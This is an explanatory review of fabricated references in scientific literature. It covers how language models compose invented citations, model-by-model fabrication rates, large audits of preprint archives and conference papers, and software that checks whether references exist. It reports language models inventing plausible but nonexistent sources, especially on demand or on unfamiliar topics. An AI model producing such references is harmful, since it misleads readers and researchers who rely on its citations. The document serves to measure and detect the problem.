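Not all 100 references are fabricated in the strict sense. One entry describes a real paper on testing chains of reasoning, but omits two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. A reader could still identify the paper, so this is a metadata error, although a serious one. Another entry shows how hard it is to tell metadata errors from fabrications from the outside. It combined an invented title with the preprint number of an unrelated paper. The researchers who had cited it then told GPTZero that something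 had gone wrong in generating the reference, and named the real paper they had meant. The reference had only the first author's name right.

That explanation matches the defence the NeurIPS board gave to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board said that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the reference, and that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It also said NeurIPS had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. A lack of warning therefore does not fully explain the failure, although telling reviewers to flag fabricated references they notice is different from asking them to look for them.

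The NeurIPS case shows that several reviewers can miss the same blatant fault, but not how often they do, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. Reviewers may have caught many fabricated references in the roughly 16,000 submissions that were not accepted.

### How many bad references survive moderation and journal review

Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring a survival rate, because they had data from before and after two kinds of screening. The first was moderation at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Its moderators, with help from automated tools, reject some submissions. The team compared the references in 30,981 rejected manuscripts with those in accepted ones. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were to works that do not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts.

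Moderators therefore reject a disproportionate share of the worst manuscripts. But because they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, an estimated 78.8% of references to nonexistent works still reach the site. Moderators do not set out to audit references, so they probably stop the other 21.2% mostly by rejecting manuscripts for other problems.

Journals have more time and, in principle, stricter standards. To test them, the team compared 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, a similar website for biology, with the versions that journals later published. The original papers all contained references that the team could not match to any known work. The journal versions still included 85.3% of these nonexistent references.

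Journals may not have caught the other 14.7%, because authors add and drop references whenever they revise a paper, and some of the bad ones may have disappeared that way. But the figure could also understate how many bad references journals catch. Some of the unmatched references may be to real but obscure works, which an editor would be right to keep. The sample also leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps in some cases because a reviewer had noticed the references. Even with generous allowance for both, it is hard to read the result as evidence that journals routinely check references.

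More influential journals are not much of a safeguard either. The team ranked journals by the impact of their articles and found fewer nonexistent references in the top tenth and more in the bottom tenth, but no consistent trend in between.

### What readers do after publication

Readers are the last people who could catch a bad reference, but those who find one often keep it to themselves, so the next reader may not benefit. Xu and colleagues asked respondents what they do when they encounter a suspicious or clearly fake reference in a published paper, and allowed more than one answer. Of the 108 answers, 36 were to contact the editors or conference chairs, 24 were to contact the authors, 40 were to verify the reference privately and take no action, and eight were to ignore it.

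Some readers also become authors and pass the error on. Xu and colleagues examined papers from eight AI and security conferences and found 16 that gave the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, a technique for making image classifiers more reliable. As with the misprinted page numbers in physics, the repetition suggests that people copied the reference.

A support error can spread in the same way. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* describes a 1980 letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. By September 2026 the letter had more than 1,700 citations, and writers have often used it to support the claim that opioids are not addictive. Leung and colleagues found in 2017 that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter is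 short, so lack of time to read it is a weak explanation for these errors.

Repeated copying also makes later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, has a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist. These entries are there only because other papers cite them. A careful reader who searches for one of these titles will find an entry and may conclude that the publication is real.

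### Should reviewers leave references to authors?

Many researchers would not call any of this a failure of peer review. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for verifying references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. An interviewee in the other study said that making reviewers check every citation would burden them heavily.

The time required supports that view. In a *BMJ* trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent an average of just under two hours on a manuscript. Looking up 50 references at two minutes each would add 100 minutes and show only whether the works exist. Reading them would take days. Reviewers already miss most of the major errors planted in medical trials, and checking references instead of methods would leave them less time to find such errors. Many wrong references don't affect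 a paper's conclusion, so they are often less serious than an error in the analysis that could overturn it.

Ansari objects to treating false references as harmless. Citing a nonexistent work falsely implies that earlier research has established something, sends readers looking for a paper that doesn't exist, and may credit real researchers with work they did not do. This objection is persuasive when the paper's argument depends on the reference, but less so when any of a dozen real papers could have supported a background sentence, or when the entry is garbled but the authors can name the source they intended.

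Making authors responsible for their references also does not ensure that anyone checks them. It establishes who is to blame after somebody finds an error, but reviewers who assume that the authors have checked have less reason to look, and readers may assume that the reviewers did. The authors most likely to need help may also be the least able to notice a problem. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with nonexistent references had 62.1% fewer previous publications than senior authors on comparable papers.

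The defence is therefore a strong argument against asking reviewers to read every source, and a reasonable one for concentrating on the few citations that matter most. It is a weak argument for not checking whether sources exist, because looking up a title requires no expertise and need not take any of a reviewer's time. Researchers seem willing to automate this check. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey, 94 respondents answered a question about whether conferences should run automated checks for broken DOIs and fake references when authors submit a paper. Of these, 66 said "yes, absolutely", 25 said "maybe" and three said no.

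## How models invent references and how many have been published

Before language models, most bad references came from someone miscopying or misreading a real work. Language models can also cite works that don't exist. How often they do this depends on the model, what the user asks for and whether the model can search. The number of these references that have been published is harder to determine, because two large audits of the same biomedical archive give rates that differ about twentyfold.

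### How a model composes a reference

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. It learns which tokens are likely from a very large collection of text, including many reference lists. When a user asks for a source, a model without a search tool has no catalogue to consult, so, as Xu and colleagues explain, it combines author names, title words and venues that often occur together in the field.

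Suppose a user asks for a study showing that naps reduce nurses' medication errors. The model might start with a surname common in the literature on sleep. It is then likely to produce a title containing "napping" and "night shift", followed by the name of a nursing journal and a recent year. Each choice is reasonable given the ones before it, but nothing in the process tests whether they all belong to one paper, so the result is often a chimeric reference.

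The same process tends to give a correct reference when a work is famous. If thousands of articles cite it, its authors, title and journal appear together thousands of times in the training text, so the most likely continuation is the correct one. The training text contains little or nothing about a paper that few people have cited or that came out after training ended.

Experiments support this account. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The references that came up most often in repeated runs were to well-known papers, and real references recurred more consistently than invented ones. The models invented 27.6% of the references they dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those they dated to 2025.

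Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields. Every model invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser reports overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are well above the experiment's overall verification failure rate of 41.7%, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

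Models also invent more references on unfamiliar topics. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. It gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

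The names in fabricated references also fit this account. Zhao and colleagues found that these names were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher's profile. The researchers who did match had published 68.8% more papers than the authors in comparable real references, as expected if models tend to produce names that appear often in print.

Extra instructions can make a model's references less reliable in ways a reader wouldn't notice at a glance. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models 144 research questions and requested references with each answer. Their software could confirm that 38.1% of the references from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet existed, and 23.5% of those from GPT-4o. When they asked for work from a particular range of years, those shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. The models almost always kept to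 the dates, and their references were still properly formatted.

Asking models for references seems to be part of what causes them to invent some. When Naser asked the models questions without requesting sources, the software found no formal references in the 3,030 answers, although it used a stricter rule for recognising references in these answers and may have missed looser mentions. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, and found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. An editor or supervisor who demands a source for every sentence may therefore get more invented references from a writer who relies on such a system.

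### Fabrication rates by model

The first measurements date from 2023. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) collected six studies in which ChatGPT had invented 51% of 732 references. According to Naser, Walters and Wilder's own test found fabrication rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, which suggested that the problem might fade as models improved.

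Results were more mixed in tests of models from 2024 and 2025. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the 13 models invented half of the 331,809 references they produced. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate, at 14.2%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest, at 94.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 21.8%, GPT-5 50.9% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.5%. The researchers checked 400 of the references that their software had classed as invented and confirmed 392.

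Rates for the ten models Naser tested ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini to the same prompts, so part of its advantage may come from stopping before it ran out of real papers it could cite.

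These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14.2% of its references in one experiment and 28.9% in the other, while Llama 4 Maverick invented 45.8% in the first and 33.5% in the second. The experiments covered different fields and used different rules for deciding that a reference was real. Naser's headline rates are probably somewhat too high, because they count only close matches as real, and 71 of 75 weaker matches in a validation sample turned out to be genuine.

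Zhao, Tang and Qian classed references that partly matched a record as "unresolved". These made up 36% to 61% of references, depending on the model and the instructions. The researchers looked up 35 of them by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unclear. No model had more than 47.5% of its references confirmed under any instructions.

None of these rates measures how often fabricated references appear in finished papers. The researchers asked models for lists of references and counted every one, whereas an author may discard a suggestion that looks wrong or that doesn't turn up in a search.

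### What search tools change

A model with a search tool sends a query to a search engine and receives titles, links and passages, which become part of the text it continues. It can then copy a reference from these results instead of composing one. A research agent searches many times before it writes a long report. Both can still copy a reference incorrectly, because the model generates its final text token by token.

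Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited in answer to 100 research questions. If an address did not work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They classed the address as real but offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it did not. A real page that had gone offline without being archived would therefore count as invented.

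By this measure, the systems had invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. The two research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that made a single search. The agents' higher rate was due to Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, at about 113 per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the models that searched only once.

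About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, which suggests that it had retrieved real pages from an outdated index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had one. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with the models making up addresses even though they can search.

Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. This cut the share of dead links from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

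Web search also reduces other kinds of invention. The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. These rates cover all invented information, not just fabricated references.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the latest seem to have largely stopped inventing references. According to Губайловский's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, researchers at Stanford University retested known weaknesses of language models and found that the newest ones almost never cite works that do not exist. In late November 2026, *Weekend reads* (2026), the weekly digest of the retraction-tracking website Retraction Watch, carried the headline "Hallucinated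 references may be a thing of the past".

Even if that proves correct, the published record will take longer to improve. Some authors will keep using older models, journals will print manuscripts written months earlier, and other writers will copy fabricated references already in print.

### Estimating fabrications by subtraction

To estimate how many fabricated references had been published, Zhao and colleagues measured how the share of references that match no known work changed once language models came into use. They did not try to identify each fabricated reference. Their 111 million references come from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a site for working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

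Their software first looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and re-extracted garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the software searched Google Scholar and passed a reference if it found a matching record or several papers that cited the same title.

Some references failed all these steps even before language models, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. Their share was fairly stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues use it as the baseline. Their estimate of the share of fabricated references is the excess over it:

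excess = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

For example, suppose that 1.00% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 1.39% matched nothing in August 2025. (These two figures are hypothetical, and the real calculation uses a regression.) Of 100,000 references from August 2025, 1,390 match nothing. Ordinary errors would have produced about 1,000 of these, so language models account for an estimated 390, or 0.39%, though the calculation can't identify which ones.

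Subtraction cancels out errors that occur at a constant rate. If the software misreads one title in 200 both before and after 2022, the misreadings do not affect the result. But anything else that changed after 2022 will look like fabrication. For instance, if authors began to cite more works that databases do not cover, the estimate would be too high.

Other faults make the estimate too low. An invented title passes if several papers have already cited it, and a real title passes even if the authors listed with it are wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their figures are very likely a lower bound, which holds only if ordinary failures did not also become more common. They do have evidence that language models caused much of the rise. The excess is larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual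 papers.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The best-known result, 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assumes that trends up to August continued to the end of the year. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for 8,140 of the 12,738 fabricated references estimated for August. That number appears to be about ten times what the sample contained, so a small error in the sample's baseline would change the total considerably.

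The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1 points. Rejecting the few papers with mostly fabricated references would therefore do little to reduce the problem.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and researchers disagree about why it took so long. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed the arrival of search tools and research assistants that generate citations automatically. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all published fabrications to general chatbots that do not look references up. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who led a separate audit, points to publication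 delays of 100 to 200 days. Such delays can explain only part of the gap. Published papers seldom show which tool their authors used, so the audits cannot settle the question.

### A second count of the same archive

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, audited 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. The team checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists. Their software compared each reference with the record for its number and, if the two did not match, searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the title. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four contained it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

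The letter reports about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. These rates are easy to misread as numbers of affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) leads with the share of papers that contain at least one fabricated reference, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, or from 3.5 to 36 per 10,000. Affected papers in early 2026 therefore had about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

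Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so that is about 0.013% of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for the same archive a few months earlier, roughly 20 times as high.

The choice of which references to check probably explains much of the gap. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the Topaz count only if it carried another article's identifier. Fabricated references without one were among the 23% of references the team excluded. The letter describes that group as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed does not list, but it would also include many fabrications.

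The Topaz audit was designed to avoid false accusations. In a sample of 500 entries, three reviewers confirmed 91% of the fabrications the software had identified. The team did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. According to Practical Neurology, the audit also could not determine why the references were false, and possible causes include paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI.

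The audit is therefore a better guide to where confirmed cases occur than to how many there are. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and other articles had 10.6, according to Topaz's interview with 林. The higher rate in reviews matters because clinical guidelines often draw on them. The most extreme case was a 2025 paper in a cancer journal, in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. At the time of the audit, journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

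### Audits of conference papers

Conference papers are few enough for people to check every reference that software flags. Xu and colleagues ran their software on 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month looking them up and found that more than half were real and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. The team could not trace 603 of the remaining 739 to any work, and the other 136 had seriously wrong details.

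This audit also shows that untraceable references are not always the work of a language model. A 2022 security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, with no authors listed. The researchers searched the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained at least one untraceable or seriously wrong reference. In 2025 the share was 1.61%. Subtracting the earlier rate, as Zhao and colleagues did, leaves 0.72%, or about 105 of that year's 14,607 papers.

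*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a sharper rise at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the three to take place in 2025, the share was 3.7%. The researchers looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and stopped checking a paper once they had found one fabrication, so they describe their results as a lower bound.

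*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest figures, from an audit of accepted papers at four conferences. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two likely fabricated references. In computing education, a smaller field, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, most of them from a 2026 conference where 2.3% of papers were affected.

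| Audit | Corpus | What counts as fabricated | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, 2020 to August 2025 | Title matches no known work, after subtracting the earlier rate | References | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references with PubMed identifiers in PubMed Central, 2023 to February 2026 | Title is in none of four databases | References per 10,000 papers | 56.9 in early 2026 |
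| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million references at eight AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Untraceable by hand, or seriously wrong details | Papers with at least one | 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers at three language technology conferences, 2024 and 2025 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | Papers with at least one | 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | Papers with at least two | About 5% at two conferences in 2025 |

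### Why the audits disagree

Audits of the same conference give conflicting results. USENIX Security accepted 438 papers in 2025, so a rate of one in 20 would mean about 22 papers with two or more fabrications. Xu and colleagues found only 11 papers with any invalid reference across six years of that conference. At NeurIPS 2025, the company GPTZero confirmed faulty references in about 1% of papers, while Russinovich and colleagues counted at least two in roughly 5%.

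Definitions probably account for part of this. Russinovich and colleagues also count metadata errors in which a real title has a substantially wrong author list. Xu and colleagues would pass these because their software compares only titles. Checking by hand also lowers a count, since many references that software cannot find turn out to be real. A re-audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), led to the withdrawal of an estimate of 17% for AI survey papers.

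Topaz and colleagues estimate that about 13 of every 100,000 references were fabricated in late 2025. Xu and colleagues estimate 27 untraceable references per 100,000 over six years, and Sakai and colleagues estimate at least 62 fabricated references per 100,000 in 2025. Zhao and colleagues' estimates for August 2025 run from 210 per 100,000 on bioRxiv to 1,910 on SSRN. The lower estimates come from teams that required evidence against each reference, so they missed fabrications that their rules excluded. The higher estimates depend on the assumption that only fabrication raised the share of unmatched references. For a typical journal or conference in 2025, the true rate was probably between a few dozen and a few hundred per 100,000.

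All five audits found an increase, and this finding is much better supported than any of the rates. But fabricated references are far less common than serious quotation errors, which affected more than 8,000 per 100,000 citations before language models. Even SSRN's fabrication rate is less than a quarter of that. A perfect existence check would therefore remove only a small part of the total error.

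### What a correct-looking reference is worth

Easy fabrication also changes what a reader can infer from real references. Before language models, a writer who wanted a complete and plausible reference had to copy it from somewhere, such as the paper itself, a database or another reference list. Inventing one took some knowledge of the field and saved little effort. A correct-looking reference was therefore good evidence that somebody had found the source, even if the writer had not read it.

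Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes the loss precise. Let *p* be the share of references whose writer found the source, *a* the share of those references that look correct, and *b* the share of the others that look correct. The probability that the writer found the source, given that the reference looks correct, is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If invented references look as good as real ones, a reference's appearance doesn't help a reader judge whether the writer found the source. As a hypothetical example, suppose that writers found the source for 90% of references, and that 95% of these look correct. If only 5% of the rest look correct, because a convincing reference is hard to invent, then a correct-looking reference has a 99.4% chance of coming from a writer who found the source. If a language model raises that 5% to 95%, the chance falls to 90%,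 the same as before the reader looked at the reference.

A real reference is also weaker evidence than it used to be that an author has read the paper cited, because a search tool can supply references to papers the author never opens. Zhao and colleagues found signs that this already happens. In papers that contain nonexistent references, the real references are also more skewed towards prominent authors than the references in comparable papers, which suggests that models recommended some of the real works too.

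### Why spot checks miss fabrications

An editor who doesn't trust how a reference looks might check a few at random. This works much better for common errors than for rare ones. If one of a manuscript's 50 references is fabricated and the editor checks five, the chance that the five include the fabricated one is 5/50, or 10%.

Now suppose that 12 of the 50 references involve quotation errors, and that the editor would recognise any of them. This is close to the widely quoted rate of one reference in four, which includes minor errors. The chance that all five references are sound is

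(38/50) × (37/49) × (36/48) × (35/47) × (34/46) ≈ 0.24

so the chance of finding at least one error is about 76%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of errors. Four errors in 50 is close to the rate of one in twelve for serious quotation errors.

| Bad references among 50 | Chance that five checks find at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.4 |
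| 8 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 76% | 1.2 |

In the conference papers that Xu and colleagues examined, nearly nine in ten of those with invalid references had only one. To have a 76% chance of finding a single fabricated reference among 50, an editor would need to check 38 of them. Checking across a journal finds even fewer fabrications per lookup. If 10 of 1,000 manuscripts each contain one fabricated reference among 50, checking five references in every manuscript takes 5,000 lookups and finds one of the ten on average.

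Spot checks do little to remove quotation errors either. If the manuscript has 12 errors, five checks find 1.2 of them on average. Spot checks are more useful for estimating how common such errors are, since the results from many manuscripts together give a reasonable sample. To remove fabricated references, an editor has to look up every entry, which is practical only if software does most of the checking.

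## Checking whether a reference exists

Several teams have built programs that look up every entry in a reference list. These programs usually start from a few lines of text at the end of a PDF. They have to identify the title, search databases that are all incomplete, and decide whether the closest record describes the same work. At each step, they can accept a false reference or reject a real one.

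### From a line of text to a search

Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier for their audit of conference papers. Given the invented manuscript about nurses' naps, it would first find the reference list, divide it into entries and split each entry into title, authors, year and venue. It does this with GROBID, a program that several of the large audits used.

Errors can start when references are extracted from a paper. Sakai and colleagues found that when a reference list ran over several pages, GROBID often missed everything after the first page. It sometimes extracted about 10 references from a paper that had 50. The other 40 would never be checked, so none would be flagged. CiteVerifier tries to correct garbled entries but can't recover missing ones. If every search for a title fails, a language model extracts the title again from the original text and the search restarts.

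Many checkers next look up the reference's identifier, such as a DOI, if it has one. A working DOI may belong to another paper, so the program should also compare the title registered under it with the title in the reference. A DOI that fails does not prove that the reference is fabricated. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, H. Kemal İlter found two real papers whose publisher displays DOIs for them that it never registered.

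CiteVerifier searches by title instead. It checks its own store of earlier results, then a copy of DBLP (a catalogue of computer science publications), then Google Scholar and finally the open web, stopping when it finds a match. It uses several sources because any one of them often lacks new or obscure works. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of how language models produce false references, added a web search for doubtful cases because a reference can look unsupported only because OpenAlex has not indexed the work yet. Two experts then agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

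### Scoring the title

A search usually returns titles that are close but not identical, so the program needs a rule for what counts as a match. CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its title has a similarity above 0.9 to the best candidate. Sakai and colleagues, who use 0.9 as well, calculate similarity as

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *L* is the number of characters in the longer title and *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other.

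Suppose the manuscript cites "Napping and medication errors on hospital night wards", and the closest real paper is "Napping and medication errors on hospital night shifts". Five edits turn one title into the other, and the longer title has 54 characters including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 5/54, or 0.91. The reference passes even if no paper about night wards exists. Now suppose the real paper is "Napping and medication errors among nurses on hospital night wards" and the writer left out "among nurses". The similarity is 1 − 13/66, or 0.80, and the program flags a reference that most readers could trace.

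Xu and colleagues found an example of the second kind. A 2021 paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which their searches could not find. They found the cited work only after an extensive manual search. Its real title spells out both abbreviations and has a long subtitle.

The researchers justify the 0.9 threshold by comparing two sets of references. Only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3% of references that language models had produced. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same threshold to decide which of those references were invented. People also checked a sample of 400 published references that the software had passed and found no bad ones, which is better evidence. But that result is still compatible with up to about 0.75% of passed references being bad. Among 2.2 million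 references, that would be roughly 16,000, more than 20 times the 739 that the audit found. The sample shows that most passed references are sound, but it can't show what share of the bad ones the software catches.

### Comparing more than the title

Xu and colleagues compared only titles because they were looking for untraceable works, but this check passes references that pair a real title with the wrong authors. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) studied 423 false references from real manuscripts and traced 252 of them to a particular real work. In 185 of those, only the authors were wrong.

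The checker in *CiteAudit* compares more fields. It passes a reference only if the title, authors, venue and identifier all match the evidence it retrieves, although it allows for different ways of writing names and for preprints that later appeared in a journal. In a test on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, it flagged 444 of 467 bad references and 149 of 2,889 good ones. This performance depends heavily on the language model that makes the final judgement. When Tong and colleagues ran the same procedure with two other models, it flagged only 361 of the bad references with one and 222 with the other.

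In *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), software searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the closest real publication. A language model then compares that record with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7.25 means the reference is accurate, a score below 1.25 means it is fabricated, and anything in between means the work is real but some details are wrong. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second language model reviews the case.

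There is good reason not to let the model judge from memory. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models whether each of 100 references was valid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers had switched on web search, but warn that the service they used may not have activated each model's full search tools.

The method in *CiteCheck* correctly labeled 88.9% of 792 physics references, compared with 83.2% for the best language model that searched the web and judged in one step. The method rarely missed a complete fabrication and made most of its mistakes on references with small errors. However, a language model created all the errors in the test references, and these may be easier to catch than real ones.

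Tong and colleagues also distinguish contradictory information from missing information. If a database record has no year, it cannot show that the year in the reference is wrong. Their program applies different rules to papers, books and web pages, and suggests a correction only when the evidence points to a single work. It flagged 378 of the 467 bad references in the *CiteAudit* test and only 54 of the good ones. When the researchers gave a language model the same retrieved evidence and asked for one overall judgement, performance fell sharply, so good search results alone are not enough.

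| Source | What the program compares | When it accepts a reference | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Title | Similarity above 0.9 | Valid or invalid |
| Zhao, Tang and Qian | Weighted score for the whole entry | Score of at least 0.85 | Existing, unresolved (0.60 to 0.85) or fabricated |
| *CiteAudit* | Title, authors, venue and identifier | All fields agree | Real or fake |
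| Khajavi and colleagues | All fields, scored by a language model | Score of at least 7.25 out of 10 | Exact, minor error or major error |
| Tong and colleagues | Fields that suit the type of source | No real contradiction | Real or fake, with a correction if one work fits |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Existence and author list | Work exists and authors broadly agree | Sound or likely hallucinated |

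These programs are cheap to run, at about four US cents per paper when Russinovich and colleagues scanned a whole conference, but their results are much less reliable, at least when outsiders test them. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker, Russinovich and colleagues' program, found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 bad ones. The test was small, and 26 of the bad references came from one document. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, gaps in databases and limits on automated searches, and they advise users to check every flag by hand.

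The number of flagged references in a paper can help people decide which papers to check first. Sakai and colleagues reviewed 2,950 papers with at least one flag. They confirmed a fabrication in 5% of the papers with one flag and in 77% of those with four or more, probably because parsing errors seldom affect several entries in the same list. But a reviewer who skipped the papers with one flag would have missed 123 of the 295 papers with a confirmed fabrication.

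### "Not found" and "not checked"

A search can return nothing because no record exists or because the search never ran properly. Databases limit how many automated queries they accept, and some block them altogether. During İlter's audit, DBLP blocked automated requests and arXiv's title search stopped working partway through. If a program records every empty result as "no match", a database outage can make many real references look fabricated.

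İlter therefore used "not found" only when every search had finished without a match, and "not checked" when a search had failed or an entry contained too little text. Seven of the 138 "not found" references turned out to be fabricated, compared with none of the 23 that were still "not checked" after a second round of searches. The other "not found" entries were mostly real papers, web pages, reports and entries with damaged text.

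A "not found" result is therefore a reason to look further, and how strongly it suggests fabrication depends on where the reference came from. In published papers, where fabrications are rare, most unmatched references are not fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* likewise found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were metadata errors or acceptable variants. Naser found the opposite for references generated by language models. Another model with web search rechecked 75 references labelled as hallucinated and found that only 8 were real.

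### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

These distinctions matter, and İlter at first got them wrong. Version 1 of the audit, published in January 2026, covered 50 survey papers about language models. İlter's software could not trace 17.0% of their citations to anything online. İlter took this as evidence that invented references were endemic and argued that the true rate was probably higher.

The 17.0% included every failure, although the paper attributed 78.5% of them to parsing problems. A reader then asked how the two figures fitted together. İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the result in version 2, published in November 2026.

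The software often lost the spaces between words when it read the PDFs, so it could not match some correct titles. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contain 3,079 references, about a third of the total, but version 1 still presented its results as covering all 50.

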